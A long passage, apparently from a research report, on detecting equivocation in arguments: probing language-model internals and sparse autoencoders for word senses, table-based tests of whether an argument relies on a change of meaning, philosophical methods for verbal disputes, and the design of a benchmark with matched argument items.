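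Attention alone doesn't show that a head matters, so Rivière and Trott disabled the target heads by zeroing the parameters that control where they attend. They then compared the loss in score with the loss from disabling other heads in the same layers. In the smallest model, disabling the target heads lowered the score further than disabling the others did, by about 21% of the intact model's score. In the larger model, the extra loss averaged only 0.001 across layers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and was undetectable in the best layer. The larger model has 384 heads, and some of the others probably perform the same function.

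A detector based on one head would therefore be fragile, and might not even work on the same model trained again. When Rivière and Trott examined nine more training runs of the smallest model, the head that attended most to the clue was in the third layer in about half the runs and the fourth in the rest. They also did not test whether these heads respond only to ambiguous words or would respond the same way to "marinated pork". In all their sentences the clue is at most a few words away, whereas a contract may define a term many pages before using it.

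### Polysemous words and polysemantic neurons

"Polysemous" and "polysemantic" are easy to confuse. A polysemous word has several related senses, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one image model. Polysemantic neurons may be rarer than researchers once thought. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in one Qwen model have one main function when positive and negative activity are counted separately.

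A neuron with one clear function may still not distinguish between a word's senses. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that makes the token "John" more likely both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron that did the same for the word "significant" would be easy to describe but useless for separating the statistical sense from the clinical one.

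The sparse autoencoder was a response to polysemantic neurons. It is a small network that rewrites a state x as a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₂f + b₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term measures how much the rebuilt state x̂ differs from the original. The second adds up the strengths of the active features, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a single sense of a word.

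### Testing whether features separate senses

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called PS-Eval, which has 1,112 pairs of passages from the word-in-context dataset. The marked word has the same sense in half of the pairs and different senses in the other half. For example, "space" means different things in a sentence about astronauts and one about the gap between someone's teeth. PS-Eval finds the strongest feature for the word in each passage. That feature should be the same in both passages if the senses match and different if they don't.

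The best of three publicly available autoencoders that they tested was for GPT-2 Small. Its reported scores correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Same sense | Different senses |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest feature | 523 | 345 |
| Different strongest feature | 33 | 211 |

Its accuracy is (523 + 211) / 1,112 ≈ 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The right-hand column matters most for detecting equivocation, and there the strongest feature did not change in 62% of pairs. The public autoencoders for two other models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, were only 51% and 52% accurate.

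Some features appear to match senses. Minegishi and colleagues applied the logit lens to the strongest feature for "space" in each sentence. The top tokens included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity" in the astronaut sentence, and "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated" in the sentence about teeth. The evidence for "ball" is less convincing. When the word meant a dance, the top tokens were "oons", "istics" and "oon", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon". The feature seems to have represented likely endings for the letters "ball" rather than the dance.

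Developers have usually judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild a state and how few features they need. TopK, which keeps only the k strongest features, and JumpReLU, which removes any feature below a threshold, are alternatives to ReLU meant to improve this trade-off. In PS-Eval, both scored lower than ReLU on F1. F1 combines recall, the share of same-sense pairs with the same strongest feature, and precision, the share of pairs with the same strongest feature that have the same sense.

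| Version | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| TopK, k = 384 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| The same feature for every pair | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The last row, calculated from the definitions, shows that an autoencoder that gave every passage the same strongest feature would have an F1 of 0.67. JumpReLU has the same score, so it hardly separated senses at all. TopK has a slightly lower F1 although its precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 67%, so F1 is a poor way to rank the two.

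Better reconstruction failed to bring better separation, which isn't surprising because the training formula rewards an accurate copy of the state but not the use of different features for different senses. Much of the state probably reflects the word itself, so the strongest feature may represent "space" in general while weaker ones represent the sense. PS-Eval would miss that because it uses only the strongest feature, although 531 features were active at once in the ReLU version. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest comparing the whole set of features in future.

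Accuracy rose from 60% with 8 features for each number in the original state to 67% with 64, then fell to 66% with 128.

**Layers and components.** Minegishi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers and attention do the most to distinguish senses. They base this on specificity, the share of different-sense pairs whose strongest features differ. Specificity rose from about the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers, even as reconstruction got worse, and it was higher for the attention output than for the MLP output or the residual stream.

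As the researchers point out, specificity alone can be misleading. An autoencoder that picked its strongest feature at random would almost never pick the same one twice, so its specificity would be nearly 100%. The attention output had a lower F1 than the other two components, so it may have produced different features more often whether or not the sense had changed. With the standard number of features, overall accuracy was 66% in the fourth layer and 64% in the sixth, which gives little reason to prefer the deeper layer.

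### A detector for changes of sense

Comparing distances or strongest features relies on the sense being one of the most prominent things in a word's state. A probe doesn't require that, because it is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which parts of a state to use. In the made-up "bank" example, a probe could ignore the first number and separate the senses perfectly with the second.

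*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives some indirect support for using labelled examples. In its tests, individual neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labels.

For two senses, a logistic regression probe calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the model's state, p is the probability of the first sense, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. A detector for "significant" could work as follows.

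1. Collect passages that specialists have labelled with the statistical or clinical sense. Include both senses from both communities. If every clinical example came from a medical journal, the probe could learn to recognise medical writing instead of the sense.
2. Run the model on each passage and record its states at every layer, both at the word and at the end of the sentence, so that clues after the word can count.
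3. Train a separate probe for each layer, choose the best one on a second set of passages, and measure its accuracy on a third.
4. Apply the chosen probe to every occurrence in an argument, and flag any two that it confidently assigns to different senses.

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) uses a similar method to study relationships between concepts. It trains separate probes on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer, after rescaling the activations with statistics from the training set only. But it averages the states of all the tokens in a passage, which would be a poor choice here because the passage's topic could obscure the sense of one word.

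With invented probabilities, the result for a short memo might look like this:

| Sentence | Probability of the statistical sense |
|---|---|
| "The drug produced a significant reduction (p = 0.018)." | 0.97 |
| "Doctors should prescribe drugs that produce a significant reduction." | 0.08 |
| "Given this significant reduction, doctors should prescribe the drug." | 0.46 |

The detector would flag the first two sentences. The third result is harder to interpret because the state could combine both senses, or the sentence could be unlike anything in the training set. A flag shows only that the word's sense appears to change, which is not enough to establish equivocation.

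Small error rates add up over a long argument. If a probe is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will mislabel at least one occurrence in about 64% of arguments that use the word 20 times (1 − 0.95²⁰). Flagging only confident disagreements would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes in meaning.

The main advantage of a probe is that, unlike a person labelling the text, it can examine the model that wrote the argument. This is most useful for a reasoning chain, the steps a model writes before giving its answer. However, the probe can only check words that appear in the chain. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a word changes meaning in an unwritten step, the probe has no occurrence of the word to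 check.

A high score in testing wouldn't prove that the probe had found the sense the model uses. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible results even on untrained networks with random parameters. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), a powerful probe may also learn to compute the answer itself or memorise its training labels. Anyone who builds a detector should train the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, and train an ordinary text classifier on the surrounding words. If either does as well as the original probe, the model's internal states have added nothing.

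This approach remains speculative. Scott and colleagues left trained probes for future work, and there seems to be no published test of a probe that tracks a technical sense through a long reasoning chain. Even if a probe could separate the senses of "bank", that would be little evidence that it could separate the two EU definitions of "consent".

Contract terms would be a good place to start. A tester could put the narrow definition of "Trademarks" before a clause in one version and an irrelevant definition of the same length in the other. The clause would be identical, so the probe couldn't rely on nearby words. The tester could then ask the model whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name, and check whether the probe's output predicts the answer. A stronger test would shift the model's state in the direction given by w. If the answer changes as predicted, and shifts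 of the same size in random directions don't change it, the probe has probably found something the model uses.

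## Checking whether an argument depends on a change of meaning

A word can change meaning between two sentences without affecting the conclusion. One can test whether an argument depends on the change by giving the word a single meaning throughout and checking whether the argument still works. The test has five steps.

1. Write out the premises and the conclusion, and mark every occurrence of the word. If someone will act on the conclusion, write down that decision too, because the word may change sense at the last moment.
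2. List the senses the word could have, with each definition copied from its source.
3. Rewrite the argument once for each sense, putting the same definition in place of the word everywhere.
4. Check whether the conclusion of each version follows and whether its premises are true, or at least well supported.
5. If every version fails, look for a mixed reading, one that gives the word different senses in different places, on which all the premises are true.

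An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. An argument depends on equivocation if it is unsound whenever the word keeps one meaning throughout, and its premises are all true only when the word changes meaning between them, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. If some premise is false in every sense of the word, the argument has an ordinary factual error.

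A word with k senses and m occurrences has kᵐ possible readings, but only k of them are uniform, meaning that the word keeps the same sense throughout. Three senses and five occurrences give 243 readings, of which 3 are uniform. If the word occurs once in each premise, the tester can avoid checking every reading by drawing a table with a row for each premise and a column for each sense, and judging each premise in each sense. Five premises and three senses require only 15 judgements. When the conclusion would follow on every uniform reading, equivocation appears as a table in which every row contains a "true" but no column is entirely true.

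*Vagueness and Ambiguity* (Naess and Gullvåg, 1996) repeats a textbook example: all metals are elements, brass is a metal, so brass is an element. The first premise is true if "metal" means only pure metals, and the second is true if it includes alloys, but no single meaning makes both true. The logician Charles Hamblin objected to calling this a fallacy of four terms, because an equivocal term is one term with two meanings, so the argument has only three terms. Checking whether a single meaning makes both premises true gives the same result whether one counts three terms or four.

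### The highest risk first

Suppose that a company has a policy of treating the system with the highest risk first. System A has a 2% chance of causing a harm of size 10, and system B has a 0.5% chance of causing a harm of size 1,000. A manager argues:

1. We should treat the system with the highest risk first.
2. System A has the highest risk.
3. Therefore we should treat system A first.

"Risk" could mean the probability of harm, which is higher for A. It could also mean expected harm, the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, which is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 for A and 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 for B. Suppose "risk" in the policy means expected harm.

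| Premise | "Risk" means probability | "Risk" means expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| We should treat the system with the highest risk first | False | True |
| System A has the highest risk | True | False |

Each column contains at least one false statement, so the manager has equivocated. B's expected harm is 25 times A's, so anyone who uses the expected-harm meaning throughout will treat B first.

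The "false" in the top row depends on what this company meant by its policy, because the premise is true if it reports the policy correctly. If the company had meant probability, perhaps because every failure triggers the same costly investigation, the manager's argument would be sound. Someone therefore has to find out what the policy means before accusing the manager of equivocation.

A written definition may not settle the matter. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of the probability and severity of harm, but gives no formula for combining them. Instead of multiplying the two directly, a company might score each on a three-point scale and multiply the scores. Suppose a probability scores 1 below 1%, 2 from 1% to 10%, and 3 above that, while a harm scores 1 below size 5, 2 from 5 to 100, and 3 above that. System A then scores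 2 × 2 = 4 and system B scores 1 × 3 = 3, so A has the highest risk after all.

A draft of the Act in Digital Policy Alert's collection defined "significant risk" by combining severity, intensity, probability and duration, along with whom the risk could affect. Its drafters evidently did not take "combination" to mean the product of two numbers. The Act also covers risks to fundamental rights. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a project description from the German research group KASTEL, says these risks call for a qualitative view as well. Under the Act's definition alone, "system A has the highest risk" is neither clearly true nor clearly false, so a tester should record it as unsettled.

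### Doing without the word

Philosophers have developed similar methods for disputes between two people. *Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) begins with an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side. People may disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel, but they have nothing left to argue about once they notice that "go round" has two senses. The man goes round the squirrel if the phrase means being north, east, south and then west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

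Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. To detect one, he recommends barring the expression and asking whether the parties can still state a disagreement that was part of the original dispute. If they can, the dispute was at least partly about the world; otherwise it was probably verbal. Two philosophers who disagree about whether free will is compatible with determinism may find, once "free will" is barred, that they still disagree about moral responsibility, or that they disagree only about what to call "free will". The same sentence can therefore cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another.

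Suppose two of the company's engineers argue about whether system A or system B is riskier. When they restate the argument without the word "risk", they find that they agree on the probability and size of the harm from each system. If they still disagree about which system to treat first, the real issue is the company's priorities.

Chalmers also suggests replacing a disputed word with numbered versions, which he calls the subscript gambit. If risk₁ is probability and risk₂ is expected harm, the manager's premises become "we should treat the system with the highest risk₂ first" and "system A has the highest risk₁". The subscripts show that the two premises use different meanings of "risk". The OpenAI researchers' X1 and X2 notation for debates does the same for other terms.

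*Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes a similar method from a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. In the essay's example, Albert says a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert says the tree produces acoustic vibrations and Barry says it produces no auditory experiences, and both claims can be true.

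Instead of defining the problematic word, Yudkowsky advises people to describe what they expect to observe without using the word, its short synonyms or a newly invented substitute, which rules out Chalmers's subscripts. To check an argument, it is best to use both methods at different stages. Subscripts preserve the argument's form, which makes it easy to see whether the conclusion follows. Full descriptions make it easier to judge whether a premise is true, because people can get used to "risk₂" and stop thinking about what it means, just as they can with "risk".

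The replacement must also be clearer than the original. Naess and Gullvåg call one expression more precise than another if it can plausibly be interpreted in only some of the ways the other can. "Expected harm" arguably fails this standard as a replacement for "risk". Statisticians use "expected harm" to mean a probability-weighted average, but other readers may take it to mean the harm that people think will happen. "The probability of harm multiplied by its size" is longer but less likely to be misread.

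These philosophers support their methods with examples, mostly of everyday or philosophical words. The examples show how the methods work, but not how reliably people can use them on technical senses.

### When people only seem to agree

A shared word can also hide a disagreement. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess studied this as "pseudoagreement" in a part of *Interpretation and preciseness* that circulated in Oslo in 1948. *Misinterpretation and pseudoagreement* (Naess, 2005), the version reprinted in his selected works, starts with one person asserting a sentence and another saying "yes" to what he believes the first person meant. If he has misunderstood, the two may have agreed only on the sentence.

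Merely verbal agreement is more dangerous than a verbal dispute, because people who think they agree have no reason to ask what the other means. *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context* (Koch, 2025) gives the example of two prime ministers who agree to send "a strong signal" to a third country, when one means economic benefits and the other means sanctions. Equivocation can enter a committee's report in the same way. The engineers approve "system A has the highest risk", using "risk" to mean probability, and the board approves "treat the highest risk first", using it to mean expected harm. The report then combines the two statements to conclude that system A should be treated first.

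Asking everyone for a definition may not be enough. Koch describes two philosophers who agree on the standard meaning of "free will" but can still misunderstand each other, because one believes the present conversation is about a different kind. A tester should therefore ask what a writer meant by a particular sentence, as well as how the writer's profession defines the word.

Even then, the answer may need revising. In a dialogue by Naess and Gullvåg, A says that a welfare society cannot exist without socialism, and B objects that several European countries have been welfare societies under non-socialist governments. A explains that the claim was only about the influence of a social ideology, and B agrees. The disagreement seems to have been verbal, but further conversation might show that they understand "social ideology" differently, and then their agreement would be verbal too. Naess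 and Gullvåg conclude that any verdict on whether a disagreement is verbal is provisional.

### Where barring a word fails

Sometimes people can't restate a real disagreement because no other words express it. Suppose a Kantian and a consequentialist disagree about whether an act is right. If they can't use "right", they can still argue about whether someone ought to do it. If they can't use "ought" or any other moral word either, they may agree on every remaining fact about the act and have no way to state their disagreement. Chalmers doesn't conclude that their dispute was verbal. He calls a concept "bedrock" if people can disagree about it in substance but can't explain the disagreement in more basic terms. His candidates include "ought", consciousness and existence.

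The engineers could reach this point if they agree on all the numbers and consequences but disagree about which system the company ought to treat first. Barring "ought" would then only prevent them from stating their disagreement. A person's failure to restate a premise without the barred word is therefore weak evidence that the premise is empty or that the argument equivocates.

Chalmers thinks bedrock concepts are rare. For example, if two people agree on everything about a vehicle that they can state without the word "car", any remaining dispute over whether it is a car is verbal. But he has no sure way to identify bedrock concepts, and philosophers disagree about the candidates. Someone who thinks consciousness consists of abilities such as reporting and discriminating will deny that the concept is bedrock. A word for a bedrock concept can also have other senses. "The train ought to be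 here by now" is a prediction, and an argument that combined it with a moral premise about what ought to happen could equivocate on "ought".

Some words have no definition that can replace them. The narrator of *Moby Dick* insists that a whale is a fish, although he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. As Chalmers points out, he and Linnaeus could agree about whales while classifying them differently, and neither needs an exact definition of "fish". Barring the word still works in such cases, but the argument is harder to rewrite, and the tester may have to describe each sense by listing clear cases.

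People also can't set a word aside when something depends on the word itself. If a law required companies to treat the highest risk first, the engineers could agree on every number and still need to know what the law meant by "highest risk". Chalmers makes the same point about contracts and promises. Such a dispute is verbal because the parties have to settle what the word means, but it can still be important.

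### Changes of sense that do no harm

Many changes of sense don't matter to an argument. Suppose the company also has a system C, with a 3% chance of causing a harm of size 5,000. C has the highest probability of harm and, at 150, the highest expected harm. A memo that switches between these two senses of "risk" and recommends treating C first is carelessly written, but its conclusion is sound if "risk" means expected harm throughout.

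An argument can also safely move from a narrower sense of a word to a broader one. Every theory in Enderton's sense is a theory in Marker's, because a set of sentences that contains its own consequences is still a set of sentences. A logician can therefore show that something is a theory in Enderton's sense and then apply a result about all theories in Marker's sense. It would be a mistake to show that something is a theory in Marker's sense and then apply a result about all theories in Enderton's, because the set might not contain its own consequences.

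A long document may need both senses of "risk". In one report, an engineer might use the word to mean probability when deciding how often to inspect each system, and expected harm when deciding which to repair first. No single sense would make the whole report true, but neither decision depends on the sense used in the other. The tester should check each inference separately, because testing the whole report at once would flag sound reasoning as equivocation.

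**Unstated premises.** The manager might have assumed that the system most likely to cause harm also has the highest expected harm. Adding this premise connects the two senses and makes the argument valid. It would be reasonable if failures of either system did about the same damage. Since A is four times as likely to cause harm, its expected harm is higher as long as B's harm is less than four times A's, or 4 × 10 = 40. B's harm is 1,000, so the premise is false.

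Adding the right bridge will make any argument valid, so the tester has to ask whether the writer would accept that bridge and whether the evidence supports it. If the bridge is plausible but nobody has supported it, it is fair to call the argument incomplete.

**Analogies.** An argument by analogy can use a word in two senses without equivocating. Someone might argue that patients need regular check-ups to stay healthy, that a bank's health can also decline unnoticed, and that regulators should therefore inspect banks regularly. "Health" has two senses in this argument, but the conclusion depends on a resemblance between patients and banks, not on the word having the same meaning. The tester should write out the resemblance as a premise and judge whether it holds. But it would be equivocation to argue that doctors should assess the health of banks because they are experts on health.

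A writer who announces a new definition and keeps to it is not equivocating, but equivocation can still occur when an argument combines the new definition with claims made before the change. Chalmers treats the astronomers' argument about Pluto as a debate over how they should use "planet", and borrows Charles Peirce's phrase "the ethics of terminology" for such questions. Pluto is not a planet under the new definition, and a textbook from 1990 lists it as one, but it doesn't follow that the textbook was wrong when it appeared.

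### Giving the test to a language model

A language model could do much of this work if each step had its own prompt. The model would first extract the premises, quoting the original. For each cell of the table, a new prompt would contain one premise, with a source's definition in place of the word, and the relevant documents. The model would answer "true", "false" or "can't tell". The prompt would leave out the conclusion and any mention of equivocation, because either might influence the answer. In another prompt, the model would check whether the conclusion follows when a meaningless letter replaces the word. Ordinary software could then read the table, and a person could assess any bridging premises the model proposed.

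The definitions should come from the sources, because Wu and Xiao found that a model's own definitions hardly improved its accuracy. Replacing the word is safer than telling the model what the word means, because a later use in the ordinary sense can undo the instruction, as it did with "mouse" and "letter".

The list of senses is a likely source of errors. If it omits a sense in which every premise is true, the model may report equivocation in a sound argument. If it omits one of the senses the writer mixed, a premise may look false in every column, and the model will report a factual error instead. Dividing senses too finely does less harm, because each premise should get the same answer in the columns for two nearly identical senses.

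A model that checks validity may also supply a missing premise connecting the two meanings without mentioning it, much as GPT-5.2 filled the gap in the definition of standby redundancy. The prompt should ask the model to list every assumption the conclusion depends on.

Small error rates matter here as well, because changing any one of the four answers in the manager's table changes the verdict. If a model gets each answer right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it would identify the equivocation about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). In about half of the remaining cases it would still reject the argument, but for having a false premise. False alarms are rarer when the premises are true in both senses, as they could be for system C, because a false alarm would then take two errors in particular cells. This would happen about 0.5% of the time.

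Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so repeating the test or asking a second model may not expose a misunderstanding of the policy. If the documents don't show what the policy's writers meant by "risk", the right answer for that row is "can't tell", and someone has to ask the writers.

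## Building a benchmark for equivocation

The test in the last section depends on a model judging each premise correctly, and the 95% accuracy used there was an assumption. Measuring the actual accuracy requires a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. Several fallacy benchmarks include some equivocation, but they consist mainly of textbook examples, everyday arguments and misleading claims from public debate, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well models detect equivocation between technical senses.

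### Equivocation in existing datasets

*Logical Fallacy Detection* (Jin, Lalwani and colleagues, 2022) introduced LOGIC, a set of 2,449 fallacious arguments of 13 types, most of them from quiz websites for students. The task is to name the type of fallacy. The paper's definition of equivocation is close to the one used here, but it doesn't require the conclusion to depend on the change of meaning.

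*MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) combines several earlier collections and includes 200 texts annotated by hand. A model must find the fallacious passage and name its type. The paper's formal definition of equivocation also requires the change of meaning to serve to mislead, which would exclude a change that arises when two honest colleagues each check one line of an argument.

*A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can check single steps of reasoning. It covers 232 types of fallacy, each with ten fallacious steps and ten correct steps that differ from them as little as possible. In the first test, a model classifies each step as correct or fallacious. In a separate test, it classifies fallacious steps by type, with all 232 types as options.

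*Missci* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) starts from real health claims that misrepresent a scientific paper, such as the claim that COVID-19 vaccines inhibit DNA repair. The paper behind that claim had studied the virus's spike protein, not the one that vaccines produce. A model receives the claim, an accurate premise and the relevant facts about the study. It must then write the false premise that would connect them and name one of nine types of fallacy. *Missci* merges equivocation into a broader class, ambiguity.

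The table's counts for LOGIC and MAFALDA come from *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4 and other models on seven fallacy datasets. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each type of fallacy.

| Dataset | Equivocation items | Closest result to a score for equivocation |
|---|---|---|
| LOGIC | About 49, of which 5 are in the test set of 300 | Best 2022 classifier: found 1 of the 5, with no false alarms (F1 = 0.33) |
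| MAFALDA | 4 of 200 texts have it as their main label | GPT-4: macro-F1 of 0.53 across all types |
| Hong and colleagues | 10 fallacious steps and 10 correct ones | GPT-4, on 15 ambiguity fallacies: 83.0% for spotting errors, 40.0% for naming them |
| Missci | No separate class | GPT-4, across all nine classes: 31.7% of missing premises given an accepted type |

All of these models are several generations old, so their scores don't indicate what models could do in 2026. The datasets have lasted longer. LOGIC appears in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (2025) and *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026). *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) includes equivocation among the ten fallacies in a newer benchmark, LoFa.

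### What the scores leave out

The most obvious problem is that there are too few items. LOGIC's result, one success in five, has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 72%, so it is compatible with almost any ability. Only 17 of the 1,898 items in Pan and colleagues' seven test sets are labelled equivocation, and eight of those come from two sets that define it as something closer to vague or confusing language.

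The best LOGIC classifier may also hide equivocation, because it replaces phrases that have similar embeddings with the same placeholder to make the form of the argument stand out. This is useful for most fallacies. But if it replaced both uses of "the end of life" with the same placeholder, the argument that happiness is death would look valid.

The boundaries between classes are another difficulty. In the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, someone says that no Scotsman would do a certain thing and, when shown one who does, replies that he is not a true Scotsman. This arguably changes the meaning of "Scotsman". Hong and colleagues group the fallacy with equivocation, but according to *Beyond Logical Forms*, LOGIC classes it as an "intentional fallacy", along with moving the goalposts.

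Hong and colleagues also put the fallacy of four terms in a different group from equivocation. A model that chose it for a syllogism with an ambiguous middle term would be marked wrong under their key, even though it had found the error. This may explain some of the gap between GPT-4's 83.0% and 40.0%. Neither figure is a score for equivocation alone, because the 15 ambiguity fallacies also include excessive use of acronyms and treating objects as if they were people.

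Missci had a similar problem with the spike protein. One can describe the error as failing to distinguish two proteins with the same name, or as assuming that the two behave alike. The second description supplies the kind of bridging premise discussed in the previous section. Missci accepted either label where both fitted, and models confused this pair of classes more than any other. A benchmark for equivocation shouldn't make a model choose between them.

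Many of the arguments are also unlike the ones that mislead specialists. One LOGIC example plays on "ethical person" and "work ethic". Another is the argument that killing innocent human beings is immoral, fetuses are innocent human beings, and killing fetuses is therefore immoral. The label "equivocation" is right only if "human being" changes its meaning, say from a person with moral rights to a member of the species. Someone who opposes abortion may well mean the same thing both times, in which case the argument is valid and a critic has to reject a premise.

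A few items come closer to technical senses. In one from LOGIC, the writer reasons that chance events should be punished because departures from laws should be punished, which confuses laws of nature with legislation. The classifier labeled it circular reasoning, which Jin and colleagues considered wrong but reasonable. Missci has the most realistic material, but its annotators worked from fact-checkers' articles and often could not see whether the claim and the study used the same word, so Missci merges equivocation with ambiguity. A new benchmark therefore has to preserve the exact wording of both the claim and the study.

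Finally, the way a task is set up often reveals part of the answer. Every item in LOGIC and every claim in Missci is fallacious, so neither set can measure false alarms. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) added valid examples by mixing LOGIC's arguments with sentences from SNLI, an unrelated dataset. A model could tell the two sources apart by style or topic without judging any reasoning.

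Mentioning a fallacy in the prompt can change the results. When Hong and colleagues named and defined a fallacy before each question, the largest Llama 2 model's overall accuracy fell from 80.7% to 55.4%, not far above guessing. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Hong and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may have interfered with the models' decisions. Another possibility is that mentioning a fallacy leads a model to reject correct steps as well.

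### Matched arguments

Hong and colleagues' matched pairs are the best starting point because a model can't succeed on them by recognising the topic. A benchmark for equivocation can match its pairs even more closely by keeping the argument identical and changing the definition in one of its sources.

Suppose a model receives a research protocol, a hospital record and this argument:

1. The research team may use a blood sample from any patient who consented.
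2. Patient 14 consented.
3. Therefore the team may use patient 14's sample.

The first premise comes from the protocol, where "consented" means the patient agreed to take part in the trial and signed the form. The second comes from the hospital record.

| Version | Meaning of "consented" in the record | Does the argument support its conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Single sense | The patient signed the trial's consent form | Yes |
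| Switch | The patient agreed to a blood test, if only by holding out an arm | No |

A model that ignores the definitions gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy on single items would be 50%, which looks like partial success. Giving credit only when both answers are right is better. A model that always gives the same answer then scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

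A model could still get the pair right by reporting equivocation whenever two definitions differ, so the benchmark also needs controls in which the change of sense leaves the argument valid. Suppose a nurse may take blood from any patient who consented to a blood test, and the record says that patient 14 "consented", meaning that she signed a trial form which covers the same blood test. The word has two senses, but anyone who consented in the second sense also consented in the first, so it still follows that the nurse may take blood from patient 14.

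A fourth version should contain an ordinary mistake. If the record is about patient 41, the argument fails even though "consented" has the same sense throughout. Without such items, a model could score well by labeling every unsupported conclusion as equivocation. The single-sense version should also state its definition twice in different words, so that a model can't score well just by checking whether the two definitions are identical.

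A sense inventory is a good source of benchmark items because it already contains cases that separate one sense of a word from another. For example, a vaccine that makes an infection milder but no rarer lowers the "risk" only in the AI Act's sense. A clinic might plan to order fewer test kits if the "risk" of infection, meaning its probability, falls. Someone who cites the vaccine's lower "risk" to support a smaller order would be equivocating.

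A specialist from each community should check every item, for example a ward doctor and someone who runs clinical trials. They should confirm that each quoted definition is the one their community uses in that setting, and that each premise is true in its source's sense. For a switch item, they must also confirm that the argument fails whichever single meaning the word is given throughout. Ideally, they do this separately before comparing answers.

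### What the model has to explain

A model can reject the blood-sample argument for a bad reason, such as that the record might be forged. It should therefore also have to identify the word whose meaning changes, the word's two senses, and the step that fails. *Flee the Flaw* (2024) is a useful precedent. Its annotators used templates to record how each of 400 arguments from LOGIC goes wrong, instead of only naming the fallacy.

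The benchmark should score whether a model identifies the problem separately from whether it names the fallacy. In Missci, people reviewed a sample of GPT-4's answers to one version of the prompt and estimated that 87% of its premises would fill the gap in the argument. GPT-4 both filled the gap and named the right type of fallacy only 50% of the time. An answer such as "she agreed to a blood test, not to the trial" identifies the problem even if it never uses the word "equivocation".

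The answer key should also accept different descriptions of the failing step. One correct answer is that the conclusion doesn't follow because the premises use the word in different senses. Another is that the second premise lacks support when the protocol's definition is applied throughout. The answers differ because the first is based on a mixed reading of the argument and the second on a uniform one.

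GPT-4's results on Missci suggest that finding an argument's missing premise is much harder than classifying the fallacy. GPT-4 named the right fallacy type up to 77% of the time when Glockner and colleagues supplied the premise, but only 32% when it had to write the premise itself. A benchmark that points out the suspicious word would probably also overestimate how well a model can detect equivocation unaided.

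### When nobody asks about fallacies

People rarely ask a model whether an argument equivocates. They ask it to summarise a file, draft a recommendation or, in the hospital example, list the patients whose samples the team may use. Some items should therefore pair the same documents with an ordinary request of this kind. If the model lists patient 14 in the switch version without comment, it has accepted the equivocation, and the person reading the list has no reason to suspect a mistake.

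The direct question and the ordinary request have to go into separate conversations, or the question would alert the model to the ambiguity in the request. The single-sense version also needs an ordinary request, to catch a model that leaves every patient off the list. Such a model would avoid all silent failures but would be useless to the team.

Comparing a model's responses to direct questions and ordinary requests shows whether a failure comes from a lack of ability. Suppose a model detects the switch in meaning in 85 of 100 arguments when asked directly, but accepts 40 of the same arguments when given an ordinary request. It must have detected the switch in at least 25 of those 40 when asked directly (85 + 40 − 100 = 25). Better definitions might do little for these 25, but an instruction to check key terms could help.

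### How many items are enough

If a model detects a proportion p of n independent items, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 80% detection on 200 items, the 95% confidence interval is 80% plus or minus 5.5 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many items. With only ten equivocations, as in Hong and colleagues' set, eight correct answers would give an interval from about 44% to 97%. This second interval uses an exact method because the normal approximation is poor for small samples.

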